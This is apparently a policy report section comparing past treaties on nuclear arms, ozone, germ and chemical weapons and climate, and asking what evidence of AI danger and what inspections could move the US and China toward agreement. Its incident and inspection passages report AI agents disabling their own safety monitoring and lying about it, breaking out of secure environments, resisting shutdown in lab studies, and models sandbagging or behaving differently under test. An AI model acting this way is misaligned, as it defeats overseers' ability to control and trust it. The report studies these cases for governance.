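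On 19 November Trump, Xi and President Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limiting nuclear arsenals. It also gave no date for the dialogue, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three leaders also repeated a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty two years later. The five main nuclear powers endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month.

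Bringing China into a treaty with the United States and Russia would be difficult even if all three governments wanted one. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). An equal limit near China's present level would require the United States and Russia to give up more than 4,000 warheads each, and a much higher limit would allow China to keep building. China has usually refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. Xi neither repeated nor withdrew that condition in his published remarks in Shenzhen.

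## Binding agreements on ozone, weapons and nuclear accidents

The nuclear record suggests that rivals will make binding agreements when they have to give up little and each can tell whether the other is cheating. But most of that record involves the same two governments, which applied lessons from one negotiation to the next. Agreements on other dangers can show whether the same conditions mattered elsewhere.

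### The ozone treaty came before the proof

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once widely used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. American demand for aerosol sprays soon fell by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. European governments thought the evidence was too weak for such a ban.

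Diplomacy on ozone began before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. On 22 March 1985, 28 countries signed the Vienna Convention, a promise to cooperate that set no binding limits, as Kuthunur recounts for the History Channel's website. About two months later, in May, British scientists reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Formal talks on limits began in December 1986, according to the National Security Archive (2024), and on 16 September 1987 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which took effect on 1 January 1989. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

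When countries signed the Montreal Protocol, no one knew for certain what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, chief American negotiator Richard Benedick (2005) recalled how thin the evidence had been. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. The few readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had gone down. The models had not predicted the Antarctic hole either, so most scientists treated it as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

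Research aircraft were flying from southern Chile into the Antarctic ozone hole while the negotiators met in Montreal. Tuck, the expedition's project scientist, recalls in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* (2017) that the results had an immediate impact on the meeting. But Benedick says the team announced its first results about two weeks after the signing, and the last flight was on 29 September. According to NASA, one of its scientists was still analysing the data on the day of the signing. News may have reached the negotiators informally, but they did not have finished results.

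In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had declined over much of the northern hemisphere. Benedick says the report implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", both in this decline and in Antarctic ozone loss. Grundmann (2018) argues in *Ozone and climate governance* that the panel agreed on the decline but not on its causes. Either way, the report came six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

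The discovery of the ozone hole probably still made governments act sooner. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the protocol would have come five to ten years later without it. Nobody can check that figure, and UKRI funds the institute that found the hole. But Grundmann also thinks the discovery changed the politics, because people had imagined a slow thinning and now saw an unexpected hole.

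The atmosphere had crossed a threshold that no one knew about. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion without any visible effect, but ozone collapsed once chlorine passed about two parts per billion. Governments agreed to limits without knowing where the danger began, although groups in that position nearly always failed in the laboratory games. The most likely reason for the difference is that restraint cost the governments less.

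### Why the limits were acceptable

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reproduces estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency made at the time. The money is in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| US cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 10.4% | 49% |
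| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer, which the agency expected to kill more than five million additional Americans by 2165 if nobody acted. By these figures, the United States would gain about $65 for every dollar it spent if it cut CFCs alone, and $170 if other countries joined. In the two-state game, a country with these payoffs would choose restraint whatever its rival did. It would still want a treaty, because acting alone would only delay the damage, and by 2100 the world would have lost almost as much ozone as with no controls.

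The agency favoured controls and may have overestimated their benefit. But even if it overstated the benefit tenfold, the benefits of acting alone would have been more than six times the costs. Opponents of controls inside the Reagan administration had suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The president's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs, which helped to settle the dispute.

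Substitutes made it less expensive to give up CFCs, and few firms had to change what they produced because five companies in four countries made most of the world's supply. The largest, DuPont, identified a leading replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs accepted the idea of international controls. The ban on sprays had already reduced American producers' sales and helped their European competitors. A treaty would put both under similar rules and create a market for the substitutes.

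European companies had more to lose, and their governments resisted for longer. Benedick recalls finding an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The British government stopped paying for the Antarctic research that had found the ozone hole, and an American chemical industry association paid instead because it wanted the uncertainty resolved. The Europeans wanted to freeze CFCs at their current level and the Americans wanted to cut them by 95%. They compromised on a 50% cut.

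The negotiators knew enough to expect that cutting CFCs would be affordable, and the treaty then made it cheaper. Benedick stresses that the 1987 targets were beyond the best technology then available, and that companies looked harder for alternatives once they knew the market for CFCs would shrink. AT&T, for example, helped to develop a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit.

The protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Without this rule, a country could have stayed out and taken over production from those that joined, as DuPont had warned. Poorer countries were allowed to delay compliance by ten years. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution". According to EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer*, India and China put off ratifying because of the cost, and a fund paid for by richer countries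 later helped persuade the reluctant governments.

### Tightening the ozone limits

In London on 29 June 1990, 93 countries agreed to end production of most ozone-destroying chemicals. Over time the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that every country has now ratified the Montreal Protocol. Governments moved from a vague convention to strict limits, much as European governments did on air pollution. The ozone treaty set up expert panels to review the science and the available technology, which gave governments a regular occasion to reconsider the limits.

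The treaty's effect is harder to measure than compliance with it. Many countries cut their CFCs earlier and further than the protocol required, so they might have made some of those cuts without it. Sunstein adds that they may have moved early because they expected the treaty. The complete phase-out is stronger evidence that the treaty had an effect, because it also covered countries that had resisted the first limits and poorer countries that would not accept any limits without payment.

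Scientists can check the results by sampling the air. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) reports unexpected new emissions of several CFCs. Such measurements show that someone is releasing a chemical, but not always who is releasing it or whether the release breaks the rules. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals made as raw materials for other products typically equal about 3.6% of the amount produced, compared with 0.5% in a reference scenario. If this continues, it could delay the recovery of ozone over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

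The ozone layer is nevertheless healing. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to unusual weather. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their level in 2000.

### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for use as weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by joining. The convention did not provide inspectors or any other formal way to check compliance.

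Wasil and colleagues report that after signing the treaty, the Soviet Union ran a secret programme called Biopreparat from 1973 to 1991. Its more than 50,000 employees stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some of the germs for delivery by long-range missile. Western governments learned how large the programme was from two scientists who defected, in 1989 and 1992. If Soviet leaders suspected the Americans of doing the same, the treaty gave them no way to find out.

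Members have sent in yearly reports on laboratories and disease outbreaks since 1987, but a government hiding a weapons programme can leave it out. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for stronger checks. An American ambassador said a cheat could still hide significant work in "legitimately undeclared facilities", and American officials also worried that inspectors would learn companies' secrets. They thought the checks would expose too much without revealing enough about cheats, which is the obstacle Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. A brewery and a germ weapons plant can use similar equipment, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart.

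### Chemical weapons, and what happens after a breach

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans a whole class of weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which now has 193 member states, check that members comply. They make routine visits and watch members destroy their stocks. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another at as little as twelve hours' notice. The accused country cannot refuse, but the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

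Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons and obstructed investigators. In April 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights. They could not do much more, because the OPCW has to refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect Syria. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council. In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW did not open an official inspection because it considered the evidence insufficient.

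Iran's secret nuclear work followed a similar course at first. An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Inspectors verified that Iran kept to the limits for a while after that, but it then began to abandon them.

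Wasil and colleagues reasonably conclude from such cases that verification is essential. But defectors exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme, and dissidents exposed Iran's nuclear programme even though Iran was already subject to inspections. In Iran, inspectors could visit the sites and confirm an accusation made by the government's enemies, and other governments accepted their finding. The germ weapons treaty gave no one that power.

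Punishment depends on who the offender is and who protects it. The international bodies that detect breaches mostly have to leave the response to their members or to the Security Council. When an agreement requires everyone's consent, a single member can also block changes. Russia has blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that coordinate their controls on arms exports. The other members have no formal way to expel it and have instead imposed some new controls outside the group. The United States and Russia settled disputes more easily under the first START treaty, because a commission of their own officials handled them in private and both governments still wanted the treaty to work.

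### Five months after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. On 26 September governments adopted two conventions in Vienna, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping countries deal with an accident. The convention on warnings took effect a month later.

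The speed is understandable. Foreign instruments had recorded radiation that had crossed borders, so the Soviet government could not deny the accident. The failure between governments was also easy to see, because neighbours had lost time they could have used to protect people.

The duty is narrow, however. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a country must report the time, place and nature of an accident if the release could cross a border and affect another country's safety. Reporting other accidents is voluntary. The convention did not require countries to build safer reactors or admit inspectors. The companion treaty lets a country ask for help, but other countries decide whether they can give it. Still, the notification convention settled in advance what a warning must contain, which Washington and Beijing have not yet done for their AI incident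 channel. The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

### Climate change

Scientists agreed more strongly about climate change than about ozone, but governments did less about it. In 1992 more than 180 countries signed a framework convention that called for preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions, largely because the United States resisted them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The United States stayed out, and China joined with no obligation to cut. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and the others review it.

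Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to what the American government expected to gain and lose. Influential studies suggested that the United States would spend more on meeting its Kyoto target than it would gain, even if every other country complied. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, farms, factories and vehicles, so companies could not replace them as easily as the gas in a spray can. Sunstein also describes widespread non-compliance with Kyoto, but this was premature in 2007 because the targets did not apply until 2008.

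Daniel Magraw, in a comment on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, argues that Sunstein plays down important differences between ozone depletion and climate change and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. The objection has some force, since estimates for a century ahead depend on how much weight is given to people not yet born. But the official estimates can matter even if they are wrong, because they influence what governments do. Europe and the United States also switched positions between the two negotiations. Britain urged delay on ozone but became a leading supporter of action on climate, while the United States did the reverse. A difference in what each treaty would cost these governments could explain that switch, but a general difference in how much they trusted scientists would not.

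Grundmann argues that scientific consensus is neither necessary nor sufficient for strong limits, and the ozone and climate cases support this. Countries agreed to strong limits on ozone-depleting chemicals without a scientific consensus, while the consensus on climate change did not lead to strong limits. The climate consensus was also narrow. Scientists agreed that people were warming the planet, but their likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5 to 4.5 °C. A government could accept the basic science and still argue about how much an expensive cut in emissions was worth.

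### Comparing the cases

The table compares ten negotiations by five properties. In the column on checking the evidence, "yes" means each side could confirm the danger for itself, without relying on a rival's word.

| Case | Danger accepted as real | Falls on both rivals | Each can check the evidence | Restraint affordable | Breach can be seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still in force, mostly kept |
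| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the release is large | Still in force, narrow duty |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Partly, at signing | Yes | Yes | Yes, with payments to poorer countries | Mostly | In force and much stricter |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | In force, with serious breaches |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | United States left in 2002 |
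| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ended in 2019 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes for the US, not for Soviet leaders | No | Signed, then secretly broken |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Partly, since only the US had the bomb | Yes | No | No | No agreement |
| Full test ban, 1958–63 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not for small underground tests | No agreement |
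| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Yes | Yes, unevenly | Yes | No, in American eyes | Mostly | United States stayed out |

The last two properties best distinguish the successes from the failures. In all six successes, the parties could tolerate the burden of restraint and detect most breaches. Each of the four failures lacked at least one of these conditions. Acceptance of the danger does not explain the difference, since governments accepted it in all four failures and only partly accepted it in two of the successes.

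Evidence of danger still matters. Governments seldom open negotiations over a danger they do not believe in, so a table of negotiations cannot show how often doubt prevents talks from starting. Before the Montreal talks on ozone, about 150 scientists of various nationalities worked together for more than a year on a single assessment, and Benedick calls this shared body of data a prerequisite for agreement. In the test ban talks, by contrast, American data on underground explosions came from secret work, and the Soviets dismissed it.

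The pattern has several exceptions. Countries signed the biological weapons treaty although nobody could verify compliance, so breaches don't have to be visible for countries to sign. Visibility seems to matter more for keeping an agreement, but it is not enough, as Syria showed. The missile treaties had most or all of the five properties and still ended when one party saw more advantage in leaving. Climate negotiations failed differently from the Baruch Plan, because many countries accepted binding targets but the one whose cooperation mattered most did not.

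These properties can also change during a negotiation. In 1987 Soviet leaders made breaches visible by admitting inspectors they had refused for decades, and the ozone treaty made it cheaper to give up ozone-depleting chemicals by giving companies a reason to invent substitutes. A government may be able to create a property that is missing.

The ratings are also judgements made with hindsight. "Affordable" is the most open to doubt, because it is easy to apply to any restraint that states accepted. Documents from before the decision partly guard against this. American officials had estimated the cost of cutting CFCs before they went to Montreal, and the Pentagon was planning underground tests before the Senate voted on the partial ban. This report has no such estimate for the Soviet germ programme, so that rating is based on what the government did.

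Ten cases could also produce a pattern by chance, and the most successful one, the ozone agreement, did not involve military competition. A country that secretly kept making CFCs would have gained some cheap refrigerant and a few export sales, whereas the Soviet Union expected its secret stocks of anthrax and smallpox to be useful in a war.

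## What evidence of AI danger could persuade rival states

Governments negotiating over ozone could work from one body of data that scientists of many nationalities had assembled. The rough equivalents for AI are the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, and a scientific panel that the UN created in 2025. Governments can also draw on measurements of what models can do, reports of AI agents acting outside their operators' control, and laboratory studies of how models misbehave. The earlier agreements suggest three questions about this evidence, namely whether rival governments both accept it as real, whether the danger would fall on both, and whether each can check the evidence for itself.

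### Scientific assessments and the evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, but researchers need time to find out what risks they bring. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Rivalry gives governments another reason to wait, because one that acts early and alone also risks falling behind.

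The evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed was much stronger for some risks than for others. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. For risks from future capabilities, the evidence came from laboratory studies, modelling and theory, and Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control. They considered only work published before December 2025, so some of it was a year old by the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

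In its first report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases of disobedience are accumulating. The panel's 40 members, including two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia, serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. The report reflects a "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point, so we can't assume that the American and Chinese members agree about any particular danger.

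Their governments disagree about the panel itself. The UN General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The panel had not yet made any findings, so the objection was to the forum itself. China voted in favour, as the Inquirer reported, but that vote did not endorse limits on frontier models, and its delegate asked the panel to concentrate on building countries' capacity to use AI.

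China is listed among the countries that nominated advisers for Bengio and colleagues' report, but the United States is not. The US government could therefore treat both assessments as the work of people who spoke only for themselves, as Kennedy did with the Pugwash scientists' proposal for seismic stations.

### Measuring what models can do

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

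The ozone negotiations show how serious the evidence dilemma could be at this pace. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol about 28 months after the first report of the ozone hole. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for that long, it would grow more than 200-fold. The trend may not last, but negotiators who began with today's measurements would probably be dealing with very different models by the time they finished.

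A sceptical official could find support in the same work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is still unclear how much skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that needs judgement, and two governments could disagree about this in good faith.

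Measurements of hacking ability bear more directly on national security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Critics suspected that the model's abilities were exaggerated. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each of two skills that an attacker needs.

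Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 in exploiting known software flaws, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The gain in finding flaws was unclear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so people may have found more because they looked harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received results from Mythos that contained one minor flaw and four false alarms.

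The British government's AI Security Institute has also tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. This shows that one country can check a warning about another country's model if the company lets it. A Chinese institute would have needed Anthropic's permission too.

Both countries depend on software with flaws that such a model could exploit, so they share that danger. But unlike fallout or ozone loss, the model would also give a weapon to the government that gets it first.

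### Incidents and laboratory findings

Incidents are harder to dismiss as speculation. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it described two more in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Other companies' agents have also caused trouble. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) refers to a run of news reports about agents that broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies.

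These cases have two weaknesses as evidence for a treaty. First, the harm was small and fell on developers or bystanders, so Washington and Beijing have not been victims of the same event. Second, the developer usually holds the logs that show what happened. The Australian government took three months to learn that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its portals, and a rival government would have more difficulty finding out.

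Laboratory studies let researchers look for misbehaviour without waiting for an accident. The UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Bengio said several such worries had been "only theoretical until this year" (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*). One objection is that researchers build artificial situations to provoke bad behaviour, so their results may overstate what happens in ordinary use. But the results may also understate the problem if a model can tell that it is in a test.

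These findings may be the best basis for an agreement, because no government benefits from an AI system that disobeys it. Companies in both countries also train their models in broadly similar ways, so a fault found in one country's models is a reason to check for it in the other's. Evidence that a model deceives its operators should worry even a general who might be tempted by Mythos's skill at hacking.

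| Evidence | Do both governments accept it? | Would the danger fall on both? | Can both check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessments | Partly; the US rejects the UN panel | Yes, for several of the risks | Published studies, but not companies' private data |
| Measured capabilities | Partly; experts dispute how much they mean | Yes, but the leader also gains | On public models; otherwise only with the developer's permission |
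| Incidents | Hard to deny once a company admits them | Not so far | Rarely, because developers hold the logs |
| Laboratory misbehaviour | Partly; relevance to ordinary use is disputed | Yes, if both build similar systems | Yes, on models that anyone can download |

The ratings in the second column are the least certain, because governments say little about which studies they believe.

### The zone of ambiguity

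Anthropic hoped that the capability thresholds in its first safety framework would help build agreement about risk. When a model crossed a threshold, the company would add safeguards, then show its evidence to governments and competitors to persuade them to act too. In February 2026 it reported that this had mostly not happened, because its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon, because that also takes materials and laboratory skill. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

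Some invented numbers show why an easy test can't settle an argument. Suppose government A thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, and government B puts it at 20%. On the easy test, 95% of dangerous models pass, but so do 80% of harmless ones. On a harder test, 95% of dangerous models pass and only 5% of harmless ones do. If the model passes, the two governments should revise their beliefs as follows:

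| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 50% | 20% |
| After a pass on the easy test | 54% | 23% |
| After a pass on the harder test | 95% | 83% |

The easy test leaves A's and B's estimates slightly further apart. It was more useful when models failed it, because a failure would have lowered A's estimate to 20% and B's to about 6%. Nearly every new model now passes, so the result can't reassure or alarm anyone.

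The same problem has appeared with AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic's models cross its threshold for this danger when their abilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. METR studied the company from the inside in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate of the rate of improvement as roughly twice that between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The two baselines differ slightly, but a threshold of two falls well inside that range. Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, says she thinks it already has.

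Players in the laboratory games mostly failed to cooperate when they didn't know where the line was. Rival states that can't tell whether a model has crossed a line are in much the same position.

Anthropic adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out the danger. Two governments could do the same by agreeing that a developer must show that its model is safe, so that the rule would apply even when the evidence was uncertain. This works while the safeguards are affordable, as Anthropic found with the filters that block dangerous requests. If the rule required a pause, uncertainty alone would stop many harmless models, and each government would be tempted to accept its own evidence of safety too easily.

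### Why a rival may read a warning as strategy

Much of the best evidence comes from American companies, and officials in both capitals have treated their warnings as a trick that helps the other side. The suspicion has some basis. A company that calls its models dangerous may want to burden smaller competitors with rules, preserve limits on chip sales to China, or impress investors. Anthropic made its statement about accelerating research in a filing for prospective investors, who could have read it as a promise of rapid growth, although companies also disclose risks in such filings to protect themselves legally.

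Secrecy makes warnings about AI harder for rival states to believe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An official in Beijing can therefore read METR's conclusion but cannot check it against that evidence. The precaution is sensible, because proof that AI can speed up AI research may contain instructions for doing so, and the more persuasive the details are, the more they help a rival speed up its own research.

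People find a warning easier to believe when it embarrasses whoever issues it. OpenAI had little to gain commercially by reporting that its agents disobeyed and lied. China has produced evidence of this kind too. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report in which a research institute close to the Chinese government tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two of them high risk. One of the institute's concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from them. American officials are unlikely to suspect a Chinese institute of inventing dangers in Chinese models, though they might suspect it of playing them down.

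An international author may also make a warning more persuasive. Chinese state-backed media had accused Amodei of fearmongering, but China Daily, a state newspaper, quoted Bengio on the "daunting challenges" of AI progress when it covered the 2026 safety report. The two warnings were not identical, so this is only weak evidence that it matters who gives the warning.

### What each side says it fears

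In February 2025, a new Chinese national emergency plan listed AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China needed "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. The 2025 version of the government's non-binding AI safety framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had already joined foreign colleagues in asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies.

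None of this shows how likely Chinese leaders think a disaster is. A government may list an emergency it considers unlikely, and Chinese rules still deal mainly with content and ordinary security.

In the United States, the clearest official statements about catastrophe come from state governments. California's SB 53 lists as risks help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developers' control, which closely matches the Chinese framework. Federal officials have spoken more about losing the AI race and about foreign control. The American delegate told the UN that it should not stifle technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios warned in New Delhi against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control". Yet the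 same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, which suggests that it is more concerned than its speeches imply.

People who build the technology often sound more alarmed. Hyams recounts that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that colleagues "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Before that month's summit, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged the United States and China to slow AI development together. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, described both leaders as seemingly uninterested.

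Experts in both countries therefore describe similar dangers, and so do some official texts. In the two-state game, this may mean that each government's estimate of the risk of disaster is higher than the other realises, or that the experts have failed to convince the people who decide.

### What inspectors could check

Even if rival governments agreed about the danger, each would want to know whether the other was keeping its word. In 2023, Baker compared this problem with nuclear arms control and was cautiously optimistic. He looked at one case, limits on training models with very large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would enforce these limits partly through mechanisms built into the chips. He concluded that the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed, but only after substantial preparation. Engineers would need affordable ways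 to inspect chips without exposing their owners' data, and governments would need to set up a limited inspection system early so that they could expand it quickly once they wanted to.

Chips are probably the easiest part to monitor. According to the UN panel, one company holds at least 80% of the world market at each of several steps in the supply chain: ASML in the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in advanced production and Nvidia in chip design. Inspectors could count most new chips by watching a few factories. They would have more trouble counting chips already sold and those that China makes for itself.

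Large data centres are visible, and states have disclosed comparably sensitive sites before. Nearly all countries declare where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapons bases. But Baker's history also shows that early inspections of civilian nuclear programmes concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. They might not be able to fix an AI agreement after a similar failure, because a developer that finished a forbidden model in a hidden data centre could copy it anywhere.

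Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing. Baker thought mechanisms built into the chips might show whether a large training run had broken the rules, but that they needed more research. The 2025 proposal for hardware-enabled guarantees estimates when such an agreement would deter cheating, but the estimate is useful only if the hardware can withstand tampering by a government that owns it. The AI company employees who wrote to Washington in July 2026 asked it to support work on tools for pacing AI development, which suggests the tools were not yet ready.

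Technical change has also weakened the case for watching only the largest training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and from giving it more computing power while it works. A country could keep to a limit on initial training and still make its models much more capable. Inspectors would have to watch many more data centres, including those that run ordinary commercial services.

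The remaining option is to test the finished models. Unlike a nuclear missile, which does not change when an inspector counts it, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It would also be easy to cheat by instructing a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, a possibility the UN panel points out. Researchers are trying to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings, but for a closed model they need deeper access than companies usually give.

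METR's study of Anthropic suggests what an AI inspection might look like. The evaluators saw confidential evidence and could publish their main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic could remove sensitive details, but METR could disclose that details had been removed and say whether its findings depended on them. This resembles Coe and Vaynman's independent inspector, who reports on compliance and keeps everything else secret. But much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own researchers were unsure how to weigh it. A rival would therefore have to trust the inspector's judgement as well as its honesty, and China has little reason to trust an American organisation chosen by an American company.

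### Running the same tests

American and Chinese scientists could avoid some of these problems by starting with a model that neither side has to hand over. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an institute in each country could download the same model, run a test agreed in advance, and compare results. If the results differed, the scientists could look for the reason in their methods. If they matched, each government would have evidence from its own computers and know that the other had it too. Evidence of danger obtained this way could raise each government's estimate of the risk and its confidence that the other agrees.

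Testing whether a model deceives its operators or resists shutdown reveals much less that a rival could use than testing its knowledge of hacking or weapons. Once both sides trusted the testing method, each could run it on its own secret models and report the results. The other side couldn't verify those results directly, but it could question them if closed models always did suspiciously better than open ones.

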